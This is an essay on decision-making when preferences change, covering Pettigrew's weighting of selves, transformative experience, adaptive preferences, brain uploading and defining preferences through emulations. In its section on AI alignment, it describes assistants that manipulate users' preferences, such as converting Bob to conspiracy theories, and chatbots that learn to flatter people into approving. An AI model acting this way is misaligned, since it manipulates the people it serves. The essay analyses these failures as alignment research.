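People who have had the treatment tell Nora they are glad they had it. She should expect this, because the enhanced self values its own life at 9 and her old life at 2. But if she refuses the treatment, she will be glad about that too, because she values her present life at 10 and the enhanced one at 6.

Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is always a bad argument for a choice, and gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have the other, but it would plainly be wrong to conclude that she may as well conceive now.

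In a lighter example, a diner chooses between two menus. The first offers lemon sorbet, with a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second offers chocolate ice cream, with a pill that makes him hate both desserts, chocolate slightly less. He will wish he had the other dessert only if he chooses the first menu, but he should still choose it because he will enjoy his dessert. He should consider how much his later self will like what he gets, not whether that self would rather have had something else. For Nora, this means comparing the enhanced self's 9 with the 10 she would have if she stayed, and ignoring the enhanced self's 2.

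In a later article, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised in 2019 about nudges, or ways of presenting options that steer people's choices. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. But if the nudge leads to an experience that changes their values, they may approve only because of that change.

The second rule avoids this mistake but has a different problem. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being happily married to Sam, devoted to his friends and family, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. He then imagined being offered a pill that would replace all these attachments with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would make him more satisfied with his life. If we follow the second rule and judge each life by the preferences held in it, he should take the pill and leave Sam.

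John Rawls objected that people who thought this way would be "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. It is hard to see how someone could love Sam and also be willing to swap him for whatever was easiest to enjoy.

Some philosophers reply that we have reason to satisfy preferences but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. They compare this to the view that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. Arneson's love for Sam exists whether or not he takes the pill, and taking it would frustrate that love, whereas refusing would frustrate nothing because the taste for sermons would never exist.

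This explains why the pill seems so bad, but it may also exclude benefits that should count. A child's future love of reading won't exist unless someone teaches her to read, yet it seems a good thing to give her. A compromise would count newly created satisfactions only when they are much larger than the losses. That could justify teaching the child and let Arneson refuse a pill that made him only slightly more satisfied, but it would also justify taking a powerful enough pill.

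### Giving every self a vote

Pettigrew offers a more careful version of the third rule. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a summary of his book for general readers, he says he wrote the book after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might change what he valued, and came to think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves.

No member of the collective could reasonably complain if Nora relied on her own best estimates of the facts, but they could if she considered only her own wants. She should therefore score each outcome by the weighted average of the utilities her different selves assign to it, and choose the outcome with the highest average. If she is unsure what will happen, she averages again over the possibilities, as in ordinary expected utility theory.

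There is one important difference from the third rule in the table. In Pettigrew's version, a self votes on an outcome only if it exists in that outcome. If Nora refuses the treatment, there will never be an enhanced self to look down on the choir. Her later self will still value her life at 10, so the totals are

Staying: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 10

Enhanced life: 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 9 = 8.25

Nora should therefore stay as she is. No choice of weights would change this result, because 6 and 9 are both below 10.

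The rule can favour change in other cases. Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which she values at 5, and police work, which she values at 3. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would then value the job at 10. Under the rule, she should join if her present self's weight is below 5/7.

Pettigrew thinks people may reasonably give less weight to selves whose values and memories are further from their own. For example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that after retiring he would prefer to leave the money to his children. The more strongly his retired self opposes the gift, the further that self's values are from his present ones, and the less weight it gets. Pettigrew's view also gives some protection against Arneson's pill, since a self that no longer loved any of the people one loves now would get little weight.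 It suggests that a weight of 0.75 is too high for Nora's enhanced self.

*Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) summarises Pettigrew's view that past selves can sometimes have a claim too, because we owe them something when we benefit from their sacrifices. If Nora gave up holidays in her twenties to pay for singing lessons, her younger self might deserve a say.

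Burri objects that the theory provides less guidance than it seems to, because rationality alone puts almost no limits on the weights. She imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but will want to give it to charity when she is older. If closeness determines the weights, Fernanda should commit to the portraits. But it seems reasonable for her to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory can accommodate this by letting moral quality affect the weights, but then she makes most of the decision when she chooses the weights. Burri still recommends the book because she thinks no decision theory could do much better.

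The objection is stronger for enhancement, because people disagree about how to judge the distance between the selves. Those who admire the enhanced Nora will see it as progress, while others will see it as a reason to ignore her.

The recommendation can also depend on how finely Nora describes the outcomes. Pettigrew answers that she should describe them in enough detail to cover everything that any of her selves would ever care about. This is hard even for someone choosing a career, and it may be impossible for Nora, because her enhanced self might care about things for which she currently has no concepts.

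### Choices we can't imagine our way into

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul raises a more basic difficulty. Nora may have no way to fill in the table, because we can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. In Paul's best-known example, someone has a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have already done it, and they say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it.

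Some experiences also change what a person values. Paul calls these personally transformative. Having a child is often transformative in both ways, and Nora's enhancement would be too. Expected utility theory requires a number for each outcome, but Nora can't imagine what the enhanced life would be like, so she has no basis for the 9 in the table, and perhaps none for the 6. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally in the standard way, which is to imagine each outcome and judge how much they would value it.

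Pettigrew and others reply that Nora can treat the value of the enhanced life like any other uncertain fact. Suppose she estimates, from people like her who have had the treatment, a one in three chance that her enhanced self would value its life at 15 and a two in three chance that the value would be 6. The weighted average is 9, and she can use it without knowing what the life feels like.

Paul answers that a decision made this way would not be authentic. Someone who had a child only because a survey found that parents like her were satisfied would be treating her own life as if it were a stranger's. Sarah Moss makes the related objection that statistics about other people may not give Nora the kind of knowledge about her own case that she needs to act. Paul suggests that Nora could instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life and its preferences are like, regardless of whether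 she would enjoy them.

Ruling out statistics seems too strict. Patients use them to choose between operations, and few people would call those decisions inauthentic. A desire for discovery may be a good reason to try something new, but Nora would still have to decide how much of her present life to risk for it. Paul's objection is more serious for the first people to try a new enhancement, because there is nobody like them to survey.

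Even with a good survey, Nora would need to know whether an enhanced person who rates her life at 9 means the same thing by 9 as Nora does.

### Putting two selves on one scale

Because the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, we can divide all the enhanced self's numbers by ten and still describe her preferences correctly. Her old life now scores 0.2 and her enhanced life 0.9. She wants exactly what she wanted before, but the weighted totals are now

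Staying: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 2.65

Enhanced life: 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 2.175

The third rule now favours staying. Dividing by anything more than 5.25 reverses the original result. The second rule has the same problem, since we compare 10 with 9 using the original numbers, but 10 with 18 if we double the enhanced self's numbers. Only the first rule avoids this problem, because it never combines two selves' numbers.

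The other rules give a verdict only if the two selves' preferences are comparable, meaning that there is some fact about whether the enhanced self's love of mathematics is stronger or weaker than the present Nora's love of singing. How much comparability we need depends on the rule. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) studies the same requirement in groups whose members' preferences change. If we add up the members' utilities, we can add a different constant to each member's numbers without affecting the result, but we can multiply them only by the same factor for everyone. Similarly, adding 5 to both of the enhanced self's original scores raises both totals under the third rule by 3.75, so the enhanced life still scores 4.25 higher.

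Pettigrew's version also needs the different selves' scores to share a zero point. The enhanced self's scores count only toward the enhanced life, so adding 5 to them raises that life from 8.25 to 12, moving it above staying, which remains at 10.

The simplest way to fix a common scale is to assign a utility of 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. But Pettigrew points out that someone with a dark imagination could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by thinking up worse tortures. Such a scale would be especially unfair to the enhanced Nora. If she could imagine far better and far worse lives than her present self can, the gap between mathematics and the choir would take up a smaller part of her scale, and her preference would count for less only because she could imagine more.

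John Harsanyi proposed a more promising method, based on what philosophers call extended preferences. An ordinary preference compares outcomes. An extended preference compares being one person in one situation with being another person in another, complete with that person's tastes. Nora would rank four possibilities and then say which gambles between the best and the worst of them are as good as each of the others. On the original numbers, her answers would be as follows:

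| Possibility | Utility | Equally good chance of the best rather than the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Her present life with her present tastes | 10 | 1 |
| The enhanced life with her enhanced tastes | 9 | 7/8 |
| The enhanced life with her present tastes | 6 | 1/2 |
| Her present life with her enhanced tastes | 2 | 0 |

If the smaller scale were right, Nora would consider being the enhanced mathematician only as good as a gamble with a 1/14 chance of her present life with her present tastes, and otherwise the worst possibility. So the choice between the two scales is no longer arbitrary, because it depends on whether her answer is nearer to 7/8 or 1/14.

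But to give that answer, Nora has to know what it is like to have her enhanced self's tastes. Pettigrew doubts that he can compare losing his job as he is now with being a parent whose child loses a job, and Paul denies that anyone can make such a comparison before a transformative experience. Nora's enhanced self might also give a different answer. Harsanyi hoped that well-informed people would all have the same extended preferences, because the same psychological laws determine everyone's tastes. John Broome replied that knowing what causes a preference doesn't tell anyone how to rank having it. If the two Noras disagree about the gamble, there is still no common scale for their two sets of preferences.

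Pettigrew therefore relies on memory. Before the treatment, Nora valued the choir at 10 and the mathematical life at 6, a gap of 4. Afterwards, she might remember that gap and judge that the choir has lost twice that much value for her, while the mathematical life has gained three quarters of it. The choir then falls to 2 and the mathematical life rises to 9. Two such judgements are enough to fix both the unit and the zero.

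This is plausible for ordinary changes, since most people can say roughly how much more they care about their work than they did ten years ago. But Nora would need the answer before the treatment, and could get it only from people who had already been treated. Like the clever chimpanzee, those people might have lost their sense of how good the old life felt.

### When people adapt to what they have

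People often come to prefer what they have, which is another reason to be suspicious of a later self's approval. Jon Elster discussed the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person loses interest in something because it is out of reach, without choosing or even noticing the change. A woman who has never been allowed to study may say that she doesn't want to, and if we judge her life by her own preferences, we will find little wrong with it.

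Both the present and the enhanced Nora may undervalue what they can't have. The enhanced Nora may despise the choir because she can no longer enjoy it. The present Nora may value mathematics at only 6 because she was bad at it at school and learned not to mind. One test is to make the activity accessible and see whether her preference changes. If a few good lessons made her love proofs, we should trust the original 6 less. The enhanced Nora can't be tested as easily unless doctors can reverse the treatment.

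Not every adaptation is suspect. People who fail to get into the career they wanted are usually better off if they learn to enjoy the one they have than if they stay bitter. In a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner argued that such a preference can give a person good reasons to act if the person would endorse it on reflection.

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive preferences" in a different sense, and thinks they make welfare comparisons possible. Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but a policy can also change those preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares judging such a policy this way to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Such a rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changed.

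His condition is that people are biased towards wherever they are. Suppose someone living in Berlin would prefer to live in Paris. If her preferences are adaptive in this sense, she will still prefer Paris after she has moved there and got used to it.

This doesn't settle Nora's case directly, because each of her selves prefers its own life. Von Weizsäcker describes this situation and asks whether the only possible advice is "stay put, wherever you are". He suggests looking for a series of smaller steps. At each step the person moves to something she prefers by her current tastes, and her tastes adjust before the next one. If such a series leads from the first life to the second, and none leads back, the second life is in one sense better. We can check this without measuring how strongly anyone wants anything.

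The comparison would be useless if a series of improvements could lead back to its starting point. The main theorem is that this can't happen when preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions. The reason is easiest to see if we assume that utility has a common scale and that people value each situation most when they are used to it. Each step then raises a person's utility twice, first when she moves to something she prefers and again when she gets used to it. Since her utility rises with every step, she can't return to where she began.

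If Nora's original numbers were on such a scale, no series of improvements could take her from her present life, at 10, to the enhanced life, at 9, although one might take her from the enhanced life to her present one.

The further conditions matter. They include the assumptions that people always want more of each good and that small changes in goods or tastes don't reverse a clear preference. Without such conditions, the theorem fails even for three options:

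| What the person is used to | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| A | B, then A, then C |
| B | C, then B, then A |
| C | A, then C, then B |

Her preferences are adaptive, because whenever she would like to move to a new option, she still prefers it once she is used to it. Yet she would move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The conditions are reasonable for baskets of groceries, but less clearly so for whole ways of life, which don't come in quantities.

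Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, goes further, stating that a series of improvements never returns to its starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive. In a book-length version of the theory, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), he again aims to keep individual preferences as the basis of welfare economics while allowing the economic environment to influence them.

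The evidence that preferences are adaptive is mixed. Studies of consumer demand find that people who buy more of something tend to want more of it later. The 2013 paper also treats the success of Western society over several centuries as a kind of proof, which is unconvincing because that success has many other possible explanations. There are also clear exceptions, such as Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters. She will regret it if she doesn't write her novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would regret having written it.

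Even when the theorem applies, a series of improvements can lead to a terrible result. In the writer Scott Alexander's variation on the Gandhi example, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He might accept and spend the money on good works. He would then mind the next pill a little less, and might go on accepting until he was a murderer. He would approve of every step and never want to go back, so by this standard his life would have improved.

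Von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer a path of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know that their wants will change along the way. This holds for people who expect to grow richer and develop more expensive tastes, but not for Gandhi, who would refuse the first pill if he could foresee the effect of the whole series. Nora would have the same reason to consider the end result before starting a gradual programme of enhancement.

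### When someone else influences the change

The problem becomes harder when someone who is supposed to serve Nora's preferences can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI assistants. In their model, an assistant acts repeatedly, and each action can change both the world and the person's state of mind, including her preferences. Each state of mind has its own scores for the assistant's actions. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single plan scores best under every state of mind the person could reach. Nora's decision is ambiguous in this sense.

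In one of their examples, Bob's assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate the first dose and score it at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who would score each further dose at 100. An assistant that tries to maximise the total of Bob's scores, each based on his preferences at the time, will break even after two doses and be ahead after three, so it will convert him if it has long enough.

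Using Bob's initial preferences prevents this only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer, the assistant will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Following initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

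Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that an assistant could follow, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences the assistant serves | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she has at the start | They become locked in, even if she later suffers for it |
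| Those she would have developed without the assistant | The assistant can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her in bad ways |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the assistant leaves their development unchanged | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has at each moment, with no thought for later effects | The assistant is less useful, and may still favour quick rewards such as clickbait |
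| One set singled out as correct, such as her idealised preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may still lead her away from it |
| All those she could come to have, so that none of them rates the result worse than doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

The first row corresponds to the second rule for Nora, and the third row to the first rule. Under the last standard, an assistant could not give Nora the treatment, because it would lower her score from 10 to 6 by her present preferences. The fourth row is a reminder that her preferences won't stay fixed without the treatment either, since she will probably want different things at sixty than at thirty.

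These flaws matter in practice because common ways of training AI systems resemble some of the standards. People usually rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, which is similar to using their final preferences as the standard. A chatbot trained on such ratings can learn to flatter people into approving.

The deliberately simple examples prove that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that their eight standards are the only possible ones. They also observe that people help their friends acceptably without any theory of changing preferences, and hope that AI systems could do the same.

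We can also change our minds about an example without changing any of its numbers. If we replace the conspiracy theories with something Bob dislikes at first but that is clearly good for him, the influence seems welcome even though the scores are the same. Nora's four numbers could equally describe a woman thinking of joining a cult or one afraid to start treatment for depression, and most people would want to know which before advising her.

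Some researchers have therefore begun trying to judge how preferences change, instead of choosing one set to serve. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and that they form many of these through dealing with other people and technology. In their view, an AI system can't avoid taking part in this process, so the aim should be to keep the changes coherent, well informed, empowering and free of manipulation, and to make sure that people endorse them on reflection.

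Nora could use some of these tests by asking whether the clinic has told her the truth, whether it profits from her decision, and whether the treatment would leave her with more options or fewer. She can answer these questions without a common scale for her two selves. But the test of endorsement brings back the original disagreement, because her present self doesn't endorse losing her love of the choir and her enhanced self would.

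In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped create. Ruan proposes setting preferences aside and judging these systems by whether they give people lasting abilities to flourish. Arneson's pill would be bad by this standard if a life of mindless work and television counts as a poor one. The standard helps Nora less, because a life of singing with friends and a life of mathematics both seem to be ways of flourishing.

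## Uploading: copying, altering and defining a person's preferences

Nora's treatment has so far worked on her living brain. Uploading would replace that brain with a copy running on a computer, which engineers could then edit to make it cleverer. Either the copying or the editing could change her preferences. A faithful copy would also give researchers much more evidence about her preferences than her behaviour does, and some have proposed defining what a person wants as what her upload would conclude she wants.

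### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in emulating a brain. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how strong each connection is, and run them on a computer, ideally linked to a real or simulated body.

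The report uses the word "emulation" only for a model that behaves like a brain because the same processes go on inside it. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate her style and opinions very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

Researchers have got furthest with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from a map of about 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for adding up its inputs and firing, and adjusted only one number, the general strength of a connection. Of the model's 164 predictions about the feeding and grooming circuits, 91% were correct. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain walking and grooming in a simulated body. As Nexithon Technologies'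 *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out, this fly can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience.

Six months later, after the release of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, enthusiasts posted videos of the fly's brain playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replies that nobody has uploaded a fly. The creator of the Beat Saber video admitted that the fly had learned only one track and made little use of what it saw.

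A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the whole. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a complete map of the mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing of neurons. Better software has since made checking much cheaper.

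Human brains have about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped so far is about a cubic millimetre, and its makers had fully checked only 104 neurons when they published the map. One Chinese team has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, running at least 65 times slower than a real brain. The team knew from brain scans roughly how strongly one three-millimetre cube of brain connects to another, but not which neuron connects to which, so the simulation could hardly reproduce a particular person's preferences, such as a love of singing.

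Even a complete map would not be enough. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that two connections can look alike and behave differently. Chemicals that act across whole circuits, such as dopamine, also change how neurons respond from moment to moment, and their effects can't be seen in a dead brain. Kording and colleagues want to train software to predict activity from structure, using tissue that was recorded alive and then imaged, but the necessary data don't yet exist. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be feasible, so uploading a person would depend on some such method.

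### How an upload could come to want different things

The simplest cause is a mistake in the copy. Suppose Nora values an evening at the choir at 10 (4 for the music and 6 for the company) and an evening alone with a book at 8. If the modellers made all her pleasures half as strong, the choir would score 5 and the book 4, so her upload would still choose the choir. If they halved only her pleasure in company, the choir would score 4 + 3 = 7 and the upload would choose the book, even though it would still have her memories, her voice and her skill at crosswords.

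So an uneven error can matter more than a large one. Kording and colleagues say that nobody knows how small errors in a brain model would add up. They offer some reassurance by noting that artificial neural networks still work when engineers store their numbers less precisely. But rounding errors are scattered and tend to cancel out, while a mistake about one brain chemical would push thousands of choices the same way.

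A perfect copy would still wake up in strange circumstances, perhaps without a body. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on giving machines human values, observes that hunger makes its author less charitable and less clear-headed, but that being able to go hungry may be part of what makes people sympathetic. An upload might also run very fast, perhaps at a thousand times normal speed, in which case a two-hour rehearsal with ordinary singers would seem to last 83 days. Nora's upload would surely give up the choir, though it might value singing with friends as much as ever. In that case only a derived preference would have changed. After years among only other fast uploads, its final preferences might change too, as an emigrant's sometimes do.

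Copying creates a less familiar difficulty. If there are two Noras and one place in the choir, her wish to sing there doesn't settle which of them should have it. Someone might agree to travel by a machine that builds a copy of her in Paris and destroys the original an hour later, then object strongly when the hour is up. She formed her preferences about her future assuming she would have only one, so this is another case where old concepts no longer fit.

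Engineers could also deliberately edit an upload to make it smarter. Uploading has an advantage over drugs and implants here, because engineers can save a copy before each change and run both versions. The unedited Nora could ask the edited one why she had lost interest in the choir, and call off the experiment. She would no longer have to rely on strangers' reports or on memories of an earlier self. But each version might still prefer her own life, and whoever owned the computer could decide which one to keep running.

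### The parts of the brain that are hardest to copy

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt gives reasons to fear value drift more from uploading than from other methods. Gene editing and implants modify a working human brain, whereas an emulation has to be built from scratch. Much of human motivation depends on structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to tsvibt, these structures vary more in their physiology than the cortex does and would take substantially more research to model. A project might therefore produce an upload that could reason well but had poorly modelled motives.

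tsvibt adds that engineers would copy what they could and fill in the rest by seeing what worked. A child's values develop through years of being looked after, played with and told off. The missing details of an upload would come instead from trial and error, and an engineer checking whether a change "works" is likely to look at whether the upload talks sensibly and solves problems.

The argument is plausible, but its premise about the brain is uncertain. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which also tries to explain values by how parts of the brain interact, warns that so little is known that the neurophysiology is highly contentious. There are also reasons to expect less trouble beneath the cortex. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, the cortex has about 16 billion neurons and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion, leaving fewer than a billion for everything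 else. Researchers could study a small region more closely. The signalling chemicals called neuropeptides, which influence feeding, aggression and bonding, also work in similar ways across many species, so animal experiments may help. And some errors would be obvious, since anyone talking to an upload that never wanted anything would soon notice.

These points make the problem look more manageable, but they don't remove tsvibt's main worry. An upload that cared a little less about other people would be harder to spot than one with no motives, and might seem like a success.

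### Testing a copy

Suppose Nora's family want to know whether her upload has her preferences. They could give it a thousand choices she made before the scan and count how often it chooses as she did. A high score would be encouraging, but the upload might match her choices for the wrong reasons.

John Tuthill and colleagues demonstrated the danger in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's signals into movements of the fly's legs. Worms have no legs, and the researchers call the model biologically meaningless, but the simulated fly walked much like a real one because the training had made up for the wrong brain. Engineers who kept adjusting Nora's upload until her friends recognised her could likewise end up with a good imitation of her behaviour but a poor model of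 her motives. The imitation would be most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, which would make up much of an upload's life.

The family could ask the upload whether it still wants what Nora wanted, but its answer is useful only if a faulty copy would answer differently. Suppose that, before asking, they think the copy is equally likely to be faithful or faulty. If 95% of faithful copies would say yes, and 90% of faulty ones would too, a yes raises the chance that the copy is faithful from 50% to only about 51%. The 90% is invented, but a high figure is reasonable because a faulty upload would judge the question with its altered brain, much as Gandhi would be content with himself after taking the pill.

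Kording and colleagues recommend that scientists agree on tests before seeing any results, and that the tests include interventions, such as drugs, that the modellers didn't use to build the model. For Nora, this would mean recording how her choices change when she is hungry, tired, flattered or slightly drunk, without showing the modellers the records. A copy whose choices changed in the same ways would be more likely to share her motives than one that matched her only under ordinary conditions. The family should also measure how often she changes her own answers. If she changes one in ten from week to week, they shouldn't expect the copy to agree with her more than nine times in ten. They have to collect all these records before the scan, because they can't consult the original afterwards.

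### Selection among uploads

The values of uploads as a group could change even if every copy were perfect. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects employers to make many copies of a few exceptionally productive people, and competition to drive wages down towards the cost of the computers that run the copies. People who love work and don't mind being copied would fill the labour market.

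Suppose 90 uploads value an evening off at 10, while 10 workaholics value it at 2. Each year employers double the number of workaholics and leave the others alone.

| Year | Lovers of evenings off | Workaholics | Workaholics' share | Average value of an evening off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 9.2 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 47% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 90 | 320 | 78% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 10,240 | 99% | 2.1 |

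Nobody in the table has changed her mind about anything. If the family's tests were applied to each upload, all of them would pass.

In 2010 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued that selection might go further and favour uploads who accept being deleted. An employer could train one upload, make a thousand copies for a day's work and delete them in the evening. This is only practical if the copies accept deletion, perhaps because they care more about the whole family of copies than about themselves. Shulman called such a family a superorganism. Its members would share the same values, so they could trust one another unusually well, which might help them outcompete everyone else.

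Something similar already happens when people with some values have more children than people with others, but human generations take decades and children often disagree with their parents. Uploads could multiply within hours and keep their values exactly. Governments might prevent much of this selection by limiting copying or by paying everyone enough to live on, so it is a forecast about an unregulated market more than an inevitable result of the technology. The same pressure could act on a single person. If engineers tried a thousand edits on Nora and kept the most productive version each time, she might become a workaholic without anyone intending it.

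### Whose preferences count

When an upload disagrees with the person it came from, it matters whether they are the same person. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a 2010 essay on the singularity, set out arguments on both sides. If a scanner copied Nora without harming her, most people would say that Nora was the person in the room, not the upload in the computer. Destroying her during the scan doesn't seem to make the upload any more likely to be her. But suppose that doctors replaced her neurons with electronic ones a few at a time, over several years, while she went on working and singing. It's hard to say on which day she stopped being Nora, and hard to see why doing it faster should make a difference. Chalmers leaned towards gradual replacement as the safer way to survive.

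If the upload is Nora, editing it changes her preferences, and her earlier wishes about the edit have the same sort of claim to be followed as Ulysses' orders to his crew. If the upload is someone new, Nora's wishes are more like a will, which may still deserve respect but can't usually dictate what the heirs should enjoy.

Much of this can be settled without deciding whether an upload is the same person as the original. Pettigrew lets a future self's weight depend on how close its values are to the present self's. Two different people can also have similar values, so a faithful upload would get nearly full weight even if it were someone else. Copying causes more trouble for this rule. If a thousand identical copies of Nora each had a vote on what happened to the original's house, they would always outvote her, and anyone with enough computers could win such a vote by copying themselves.

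### Defining preference by what an upload would conclude

Uploads might also help with the problem of saying what a person's preferences are. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a way to give an AI a precisely defined goal when nobody can write down what people value. The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Record a person's responses in enough detail to pick out a mathematical model of her, such as the simplest one that fits the record.
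2. Describe a simulated environment in which the model could think for as long as it needed, with a powerful computer to help.
3. Define the utility function U as whatever she would eventually produce there.

*Indirect decision theory* states the underlying idea more briefly by defining a world's utility to a person as how good that person would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection."

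Nobody would have to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below some enormous number, which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. An AI could make good guesses about U, just as Nora's friends can guess some of what she would think after a year of reflection.

The proposal partly avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of using a person's behaviour to tell her wants from her mistakes. Christiano's model only has to predict what she would do, including her mistakes. She then has centuries to separate her wants from her mistakes herself. The proposal also makes the philosophers' idealised preferences more definite, because it specifies a process instead of stipulating perfect reasoning.

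But someone has to choose the process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists several decisions that look technical but are value judgements: whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. A modelled person who never gets hungry may think more clearly but slowly forget why hunger matters. If that person spends several hundred years alone with a computer, small differences like this could lead to very different conclusions. An AI that pursued a slightly wrong U with great power might produce a world that the right U would rank very low.

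Defenders hope that the conclusions would converge if the person reflected for long enough, in which case the details would matter less. Nesov, who thinks a person's preferences are fixed, and Wei Dai, who doubts it, disagreed about whether this would happen. One participant in a discussion of the proposal also worried that a village fool would never reach a good answer, however long he had. Wei Dai worried that the AI might influence the simulated person to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Nesov suggested giving the simulated person no information from the AI.

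Christiano considered the proposal the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but never an adequate solution. He later worried that simulated people, living so differently from real ones, might reach bad conclusions. He moved to a version in which people in the real world, protected by their AI, decide step by step what they want next.

### Preference as a property of a program

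Nesov suggested a more direct approach. An uploaded brain is a program together with its data, so a person's preference may be a property of that program. Someone with a good enough theory could then identify the preference without running the program for centuries. For example, a chess program may play badly, but somewhere in its code is a rule that counts checkmate as a win. Someone who read the code would learn the program's goal and could tell it apart from the program's mistakes.

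Nesov therefore distinguished a person's preference from both the whole program and the program's actual behaviour. People sometimes give wrong answers about what they want, and Nesov thought that a definition that counted every answer as correct would include those errors in the preference.

Nobody has found anything like the checkmate rule in a brain. *Computational anatomy of human values* states that people don't maximise utility functions. A sceptic in one LessWrong discussion asked how Nesov's side would derive a utility function even if they had a file describing every neuron and a simulator that predicted exactly what the brain would do. Another sceptic, who doubted that there was one right way to repair an inconsistent ranking, asked whether Nesov also believed in a true market price beneath the noise of trading. The comparison is a good one, because prices respond to real facts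 about supply and demand, but there may be no single correct price.

*New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* proposes a way to distinguish rational changes in a person's values from distortions, based on the standards her brain uses to judge its own decisions. A change counts as rational if it comes from satisfying those standards, and as a distortion if it comes from anything else, such as bias or mere association. A commenter objected that "one person's bias may be another person's taste." For example, if Nora loves a hymn because her grandmother used to sing it, her love comes from mere association, but she would not want to lose it.

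### Choosing the method

Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that a method for extracting preferences was the right one. If the right method is the one that finds our actual preferences, it's unclear where to begin, because we can't consult those preferences precisely until we have extracted them.

Suppose we have two methods for reading Nora's preferences from her uploaded brain. One uses the judgements she makes on quiet reflection, and the other uses what she feels at the time. According to the reflective method, she wants above all to live by her considered judgement. According to the other, she wants to be spontaneous and regards too much thinking as a bad habit. We can't choose between the methods by asking which one Nora would prefer, because each finds preferences that favour its own use. Both would therefore meet a requirement that a method be approved by its own results.

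Nesov accepted that no method could interpret every possible mind as that mind would wish, and called the choice of method a bet. Nesov thought programmers should reduce the risk by putting in as little as possible by hand and letting the method work from rich data about people, such as uploads. Nesov also hoped there might be some way to check the answer afterwards.

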